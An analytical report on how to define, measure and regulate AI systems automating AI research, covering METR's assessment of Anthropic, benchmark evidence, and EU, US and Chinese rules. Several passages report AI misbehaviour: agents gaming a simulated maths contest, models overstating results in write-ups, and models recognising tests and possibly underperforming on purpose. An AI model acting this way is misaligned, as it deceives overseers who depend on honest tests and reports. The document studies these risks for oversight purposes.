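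One advantage of drawing the line at set-up, rather than at ability or speed, is that the company chooses the set-up. Developers often discover what a model can do, or how much it has sped up their work, only after the fact, but somebody has to give an agent permission to start a training run. A government can forbid companies in advance from giving that permission, and an inspector can check the access settings. A company could still evade the rule, for example by splitting a large run into many small ones, so the rule would have to count related runs together.

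### An imagined company

Suppose AI writes 90% of a company's code and leads a quarter of its research. Progress is twice as fast as it was before AI could help much, and people approve every training run.

| Definition | Has the company crossed it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Probably | Its researchers have at least the help of a mid-career engineer |
| OpenAI, Critical | Probably not | The pace has doubled, not risen fivefold, and people lead most research |
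| Anthropic, replacing staff | No | People still lead three quarters of the research |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Yes, on two conditions | AI must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must point to more |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Probably | Most people would call a doubling "substantial" |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Unclear | AI might do all the work of one team, but not of every team |
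| Beijing scientists | No | People approve the runs and do much of the research |
| Rome participants | No | The cycle is not fully automated |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Probably | AI improves the models that then do more of the research |
| Economic Observer | Level 3, perhaps level 4 | AI leads some research, and "most of the development" could include coding |

The company is over Anthropic's line for speed but well within the Beijing rule. Two people could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether it has reached recursive self-improvement, because they define the term differently.

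None of these definitions sets a limit on the share of code written by AI. Although that share is the most striking figure, it is almost no help in deciding whether a system has crossed the line. An AI could write nine tenths of the code by filling in routine parts of programs that people had designed, while the remaining tenth contained all the new ideas.

The four facts also don't include two things an inspector would need to know to apply a set-up rule: whether an agent could start a run without permission, and who decides that a new model is good enough to replace the old one. If the company removed the approval step, its position under the Beijing rule would change, even though its share of AI-written code and its pace might stay the same.

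### Does a signature count as approval?

Suppose the manager at this company approves every run without understanding what the agents have changed. That would still count as "explicit" human approval under a literal reading. The word "explicit" rules out a system that goes ahead when nobody objects, but it does not require the approver to understand the changes.

The manager's signature alone is probably not the "assistance" that the Beijing scientists also require, but the imagined company as a whole passes because other people there do much of the research. If they left and only the manager remained, the company would fail, though it might try to pass again by having someone fix an occasional line of code.

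A better rule would require informed approval. The approver would have to be able to explain what is changing, why the tests are adequate and what result would lead to a refusal. The standard could be similar to the one for medical consent, where a patient who signs a form without learning what the operation involves has not really consented.

No single person understands everything in a frontier training run even now, and companies could object to the rule on that ground. But a director who relies on engineers is in a different position from one who relies on the AI whose work is under review. The rule could allow a team to share the understanding, as long as its members could together explain the important changes without relying on the AI's account of them. Anthropic warns, in the filing that Zinner describes, that parts of its work may become difficult for "any individual or group of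 humans to understand and control". If that happened, no approval from inside the company would meet the standard.

Approval also has to come in time to matter. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put 100 agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the trick appeared. The organisers had a monitor and a way to receive warnings, but neither helped because nobody read the complaints until afterwards.

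### If the change is gradual, isn't any line arbitrary?

The institute expects self-improvement to arrive through many compounding gains rather than a single breakthrough. A critic could conclude that any line is arbitrary, since a company at 1.9 times the old pace is hardly safer than one at 2.1.

Laws often draw lines through gradual changes. Driving becomes more dangerous gradually as a driver drinks more, but a legal alcohol limit is still useful because very drunk drivers are clearly more dangerous than sober ones and the police can measure the difference. Similarly, an AI laboratory that runs itself clearly differs from one where people use a coding tool, so the line between them doesn't have to be perfectly placed.

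Measurement is a more serious problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two falls inside that range, so the same evidence is compatible with being well below or well above the line. Informed readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own line. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it had, four days before the company announced that it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it only "plausible" that the company's July models had done so.

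Vague wording adds to the uncertainty. A company that wants to continue can dispute what "substantially", "plausible" and "significant" mean. A regulator could reduce the problem by stating in advance which measurements count and what happens if the range includes the threshold. The company would have a reason to produce better evidence if doubt counted against it.

Permissions avoid some of this, because an agent either can start a large run without a person or it cannot. The compute threshold for a "large" run would still be arbitrary, but an inspector could measure compute much more precisely than the pace of research. This suggests using speed and ability for early warning thresholds, where a mistake leads to extra scrutiny, and basing the prohibition itself on set-up and informed approval.

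### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the term itself, arguing that what counts as the "self" depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. Each self-improvement loop also relies on an automated signal in place of a person's judgement, such as a test that marks an answer right or wrong. He thinks this works for code and mathematics but doubts that it works for every part of AI research. Agents with the same training may also keep reinforcing the same ideas.

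As evidence, he describes an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the original researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but responded poorly to feedback and stuck with approaches that were plainly failing. This is a good reason to doubt that those agents could have run a laboratory alone. It does not show that a line would be meaningless, because a government can prohibit something before anyone can do it.

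A legal definition of self-improvement does not need to refer to a "self". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes only one AI system creating another, better one. Under that wording, a developer could not avoid the rule by arguing that each successor is technically a new model and that its model therefore never improves itself.

Salvaggio's question about boundaries still matters because two developers could split the loop between them if the rule covers each company separately. One could rent the other's agents and use them to build a better model, which the other could then use in turn. A rule could deal with this by making whoever trains the new model responsible for every AI system that contributed to it, including rented ones.

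His point about signals is also useful to a regulator. An inspector could list the decisions between one model and the next, from choosing an experiment to accepting the finished system, and mark each one where a score has replaced a person. Two companies with the same share of AI-written code might have very different lists.

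## How would anyone know that a system had crossed it?

An inspector applying any of these definitions would need evidence of what a developer's models can do and how much they contribute to the developer's progress. The available evidence comes from tests of models, surveys of staff, companies' own records and outside assessments. These sources often seem to conflict, largely because they measure different things.

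### Tests of what a model can do

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and estimates how long a task has to take people before an agent fails half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The hours describe how hard the task is, not how long the model works on it.

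This test is becoming too easy for the best models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by early this year the best models could do nearly all of even an expanded set, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When models can do nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few of the hardest ones. METR can write longer tasks, but to confirm that a task takes a month, a skilled person has to spend a month on it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

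AI also does better on tasks that a program can score than on ordinary work. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The same post puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. Someone can therefore expect AI to complete programming tasks that would take a person years and still doubt that it will soon fully automate AI research.

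*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests research more directly. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model then drew the conclusions. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, the model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

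Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a much less impressive result the same month. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

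Salvaggio's example of agents that stuck with failing approaches appears to come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents worked on two questions from unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both results.

### Why the test results do not contradict each other

| Test | What the AI had to do | What it was given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
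| METR's time horizons | Finish a software task | A precise task with a score | Close to the test's ceiling |
| *TasteVal* | Choose experiments and interpret them | A research task and an agent to run the experiments | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Epoch AI | Invent a training method | A goal and money for experiments | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer a research question | The question | Both answers rejected |

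The results get worse as the AI has to supply more of the ideas itself. A model can explore familiar approaches with less wasted compute than an expert and still fail to think of an unfamiliar one. The 2.3 in *TasteVal* is a ratio of compute used, so it is not evidence that the model's discoveries were 2.3 times as important.

The studies also used different models. Epoch AI tested two newer ones, which did better without fully solving the problem, but their training data already included the human method. Any test of invention has this weakness, because it stops measuring invention once its answer appears in the training data. An inspector would need a steady supply of discoveries that people had made but not yet published, and the companies under inspection are the best source of those.

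Failing such a test is good evidence that a model could not replace a company's whole research staff. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not speed up research, because AI that produces no original ideas can still double the pace if it takes over enough of the other work. Outsiders also usually test public models on modest budgets. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that the companies can run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as everyone else.

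### Asking the staff

Another approach is to ask people who use AI how much faster it makes them, but their answers can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

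Those were tools from early 2025, and newer ones are better. But when METR (2026) repeated the trial, it could not get a reliable answer. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most on those missing tasks, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long they spent on any one task. METR still thinks AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

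Researchers can still run surveys when they cannot run trials. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed both their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. The difference makes sense, because a person who finishes a report in a third of the time may spend the hours saved on something less useful. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than other respondents, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial or because AI is less useful in their work.

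Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and had already criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

The figure of 12 is not absurd, though, even if the company's overall progress has only doubled. Cotra works backwards from a doubling:

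1. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.
2. If researchers and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments has not changed, research labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today would be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

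Cotra is surprised by how well this matches the Slack polls. The match is weak confirmation, because Cotra calls the 10 very uncertain and the 12 comes from people who liked the tool enough to click on an emoji. But the calculation shows why a survey of individual productivity cannot be compared directly with a company-wide threshold.

### What companies' own records show

Companies have exact records of who wrote their code. Infobae reported, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). As with the imagined company, this figure is of little use unless we also know who had the ideas.

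The amount of code is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much code a day to the company's shared software as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how eight times as much code might affect research output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, and coding and other work matter equally, one standard economic model implies that output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If coding accounts for only a third of what matters, the factor is the cube root of 8, which is 2. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, but others at METR disagree.

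The assumption about quality is the weak point. A reader of Kwa's post replied that developers can now test more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. If so, much of the extra code was written for ideas that did not work. Developers also write less concisely when code takes almost no effort to produce.

According to the same securities filing, daily code per engineer had reached over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. The two figures may count code differently, but if they are comparable, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. No estimate of Anthropic's overall progress shows a similar increase, so code output is now nearly useless for judging the pace of research.

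Anthropic has also tried to measure who leads the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company had its own models rate the work, which allowed it to cover far more than people could read, but a model may be too generous when rating work by a copy of itself.

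The 26% figure also depends on how one counts. Suppose a researcher spends a week choosing a question and Claude then runs 19 experiments on it. Claude has led 19 of the 20 tasks, or 95%, but the researcher made the most important decision. Claude's share also rises if it does work that nobody would otherwise have done, even if people do the same work as before. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

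Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that a given rating will mean the same thing next year. If Anthropic upgrades the models that do the rating, the standard could change along with the work being rated.

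An outsider could make the figure more trustworthy by checking a random sample of the ratings against the underlying records. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come only from flaws in the ratings, but it would be unwise to make a legal duty depend on whether the figure reaches 25% or 30%.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has carried out the most thorough outside assessment so far. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on training, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They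 did not ask to try the unreleased models and did not get the chance.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for using its models, most of which METR used to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR said Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

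The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index, which places models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and looks for the values that best explain the scores:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

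The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for a given benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Far above or below that point the curve is nearly flat, so a benchmark that is much too easy cannot distinguish a good model from an excellent one. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so capability is hardest to estimate for the newest models, which matter most for a threshold.

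METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR varied choices such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

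The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration and found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. Anthropic was therefore probably close to or past a line based on speed, but still well short of one based on full automation.

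### What Anthropic held back

The study's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a removal mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

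Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is self-serving but reasonable, because if the evidence contained the methods that doubled its pace, publishing it could have let every other developer do the same.

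The public still has to trust METR more than METR thinks ideal. Readers can check parts of the argument about the index, but not the evidence that persuaded the team. METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the removals. It published the criticism anyway, which is some reason to trust it, but a regulator should not have to depend on METR's willingness to take that risk.

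METR had also planned to verify how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Had the pace doubled or not?

Suppose a rule takes effect when progress reaches twice its earlier rate. METR's assessment and the replies to it contain figures on both sides.

| How the pace was estimated | Times the earlier rate | At least 2? |
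|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9, interval 1.5 to 2.8 | Just under, but 2 is well inside the interval |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the choice |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | No |
| Earlier estimate, before the latest internal models | About 1.7 | No |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in Anthropic's private risk report | 1.97 | Just under |
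| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 | About even |

A company that wanted to continue could point to the main estimate, which is under 2. A regulator could reply that 1.9 rounds to 2 and that the evidence METR could not publish supports a doubling. The company would have crossed the line if the law took effect whenever a doubling could not be ruled out, but would be well short of it if the law required 95% confidence that the pace had doubled.

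The table also shows why outsiders who watch only public releases would notice late. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. For a model never released to the public, METR used the date when most of Anthropic's staff gained access.

One LessWrong user's rough redrawing of METR's graph gives a different answer. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and have since risen 1.63 times as fast as before, which would mean the pace has not doubled. METR's data fit this combination quite well, but count against a jump with no acceleration afterwards.

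If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, some of the apparent acceleration since then would be a return to its normal pace, though this would not change how fast the company is moving now.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

A company could also speed up because it hired more people, bought more chips or learned something from a competitor. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

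If the pace was 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On this simple count, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would nearly meet a rule that required a doubling mostly due to AI, but would fall further short of a rule that required AI alone to double the pace.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share is below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also need compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and some of the resulting progress comes from the extra chips. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling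 both makes it twice as fast.

This is a good objection to treating 80% as a measurement, but it depends partly on what counts as a cause. If the company bought the chips only because its AI could use them, one could credit the AI with the whole gain. A regulator might not always need to settle this. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and 40% could be substantial.

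A rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training late, in which case AI would account for less of the change in Anthropic's trend. One advantage of this explanation is that the change is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, even without data on internal models. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the evidence that Anthropic removed, so outsiders cannot tell how well they counter this explanation.

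### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it knows someone is testing it, and this is a problem for all tests. In a November study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

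A model being tested against a capability threshold might do badly on purpose if it recognised that the result could lead to restrictions on its use. METR has improved the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance, and is studying how well models can reason about tampering with a test.

The possibility that a model could deliberately fail tests is a good reason to look at a company's actual progress as well. A model that failed a test of AI research but did excellent research for its developer would still speed up the company. To hide its ability, it would have to hold back at work too, and then it would not be contributing to an acceleration. But a threshold that takes effect before anyone uses a model depends on tests, because the model has no record of work yet.

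### When a measurement has consequences

People also change their behaviour once a number has consequences, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for how many lines of code they write. If it did, they would write longer programs. A red line would instead tempt companies to understate how much of their research AI leads. A company that had to stop when AI led half of its research could ask people to write the opening paragraph of each plan, then count the project as led by people.

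Until now, developers have mostly had reasons to show high benchmark scores and rapid progress, which attract customers and investors. If a high enough score could halt a company's research, the company would have a reason to leave its best model out of testing, give it too little time or choose tests on which it does poorly. The existing figures predate that pressure, so they may be more reliable than the same measures would be under a binding rule.

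Some measurements are harder to manipulate than others. A company could easily reword a survey or reclassify a task, but training a deliberately worse model or leaving thousands of chips idle would be expensive. Using several measures also helps, because a company would have to hide its progress on all of them. But METR's experience shows that measures can disagree, and then someone has to decide which to believe.

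### What an outside assessor would need to see

To judge the pace, an assessor needs the scores of every significant model, released or not, and the date staff could first use each one. The tests should include some that the developer has never seen. The assessor should choose the method of analysis before seeing the results, so that neither side can pick whichever figure between 1.1 and 2.9 suits it. Trying the unreleased models directly would help show whether those with high scores also do well on the "messy" tasks that METR worries its evidence misses.

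Finding the cause is harder. The assessor would need monthly figures for staff, AI use and compute, with experiments counted separately from training runs and safety work. Even these figures might not settle the argument between METR and Tadepalli. An experiment in which some teams got a new model weeks before others would be better. METR found that volunteers can refuse to work without AI, but a company can decide which employees may use a model and when. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is probably too short to reveal much, but the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends might provide a useful comparison.

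If the line depends on how little people take part, the assessor needs records of things that benchmark scores don't measure, such as which agents can start a training run, who approved each run and what the approver knew. The assessor would also have to interview the approvers without their managers present to find out whether they understood the proposals.

Publishing all of this information would be a mistake because some of it would help competitors, but someone other than the assessor and the company should be able to read all of it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's unredacted report. A permanent arrangement with a government body bound to secrecy would serve the same purpose without a political fight each time. The assessor would also need a right to the data, since Anthropic could refuse METR's requests.

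Lastly, the access would have to be continuous. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, rightly calls METR's central finding significant despite the limits on its access, but the finding describes conditions in October. Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its earlier pace, so during METR's eleven weeks there, the company made as much progress as it would previously have made in almost five months.

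## What rules apply today, and have they held as the thresholds came near?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China forbids companies from building AI that improves itself. Some require developers to prepare for the risks, and a few of those duties begin before a model's release. Only companies' own policies have set a level of AI research ability at which a developer must stop, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed theirs as their models improved.

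### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming self-improvement as a risk. Recital 110 lists dangers that the most capable general-purpose models might pose, including the danger that models copy themselves or train other models. A recital explains a law's purpose and can guide a court, but it creates no duties. The duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of compute).

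These duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail, and developers that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its models, and the code lists AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as one way this could happen. Signatories must also consider whether a model can automate AI research. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

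This looks like a conditional red line. But each signatory defines "acceptable" in its own safety framework, so a company with lenient criteria could automate its research and still comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

The Act is unclear about models that a company uses only internally. One article exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but under a recital, models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. If a developer sells a model in Europe, the Commission can ask how it handled risks during development. But a developer that uses its best model only for research in California can argue that the model never reached the European market.

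### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

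SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes control. A model that doubles the pace of research does none of these things by itself, so its developer would have to address the speedup only if the developer saw a path from it to one of the listed harms.

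OpenAI seems to read the internal-use duty even more narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company follows SB 53 and the EU rules, applies its risk process to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the worry is that a model could circumvent oversight. SB 53 is broader than OpenAI's summary of it, because the law gives circumventing oversight as one example of an internal risk.

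California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's reported value in the summer. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission. A company could therefore legally raise a threshold shortly before reaching it, as long as it explained why.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A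 new state office will oversee the developers.

A federal law could override both states' laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but Congress had not enacted it by July, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

### China

China's binding rules mostly apply once a company offers AI to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, but exempt developers that do not offer a service to people in China. The measures would not cover a company that used a model only to build the next one.

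Another set of rules from 2023, on ethical review of science and technology, does cover research inside companies. It requires a second review by outside experts for a short list of sensitive projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that pose safety or health risks. An official could try to apply this requirement to AI agents that run a laboratory, although the wording fits a medical or transport system better.

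China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not specify what developers must do about them. The standards body TC260 names recursive self-improvement in its September safety framework, which is guidance and carries no penalties. Chinese regulators have a lot of informal influence over companies, so they may be able to impose a limit quickly even though no written one exists.

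### Washington's voluntary rules and one compulsory order

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

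The order's process begins when a company plans to release a model, so it gives the government no evident right to see a model kept for internal research. Export controls might cover such models, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Officials could probably use this power to restrict internal deployment, but they have not published a threshold for doing so.

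The administration has kept the voluntary framework confidential, so a developer's competitors and the public cannot check what it requires, including whether it contains a test for automated AI research. A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework and develop it openly (ARI, 2026). In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

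On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December.

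Each company has agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. None of the dated commitments mentions self-improvement. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The administration is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

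| Instrument | Status | What it asks if AI can automate research | Does it cover internal use? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is optional | Assess loss of control; signatories may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable | Unclear if the company never sells the model in Europe | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Follow the developer's own published framework | Yes, for catastrophic risks | State attorney general |
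| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | State attorney general and a new office |
| Chinese rules | In force, alongside voluntary guidance | Nothing specific | Only through ethics review | Several ministries and regulators |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary, details secret | Nothing specific in public | No evident duty | Federal agencies, with export controls as a separate power |
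| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December | Nothing specific | Depends on the standards each company writes | The companies and their boards |

No row contains a binding limit on self-improvement. The EU code and SB 53 come closest, but both rely on a framework that the developer writes. This gives the companies' own promises some legal weight, so it matters more how easily they can change them.

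### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

By March 2025 the policy applied this to AI research in two steps. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. If a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights much better against theft. It would have to stop training more capable models if it could not meet the standard in time.

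Similar promises were common in 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company policies commonly included conditions for halting development and plans to update the policies themselves. Companies had therefore promised both to stop at certain levels and to keep revising the documents that defined those levels.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding measures are in the second group. Anthropic would now consider a delay if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training while others raced ahead would not help anyone. In exchange, the company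 promised regular risk reports, more outside review and a public list of safety goals.

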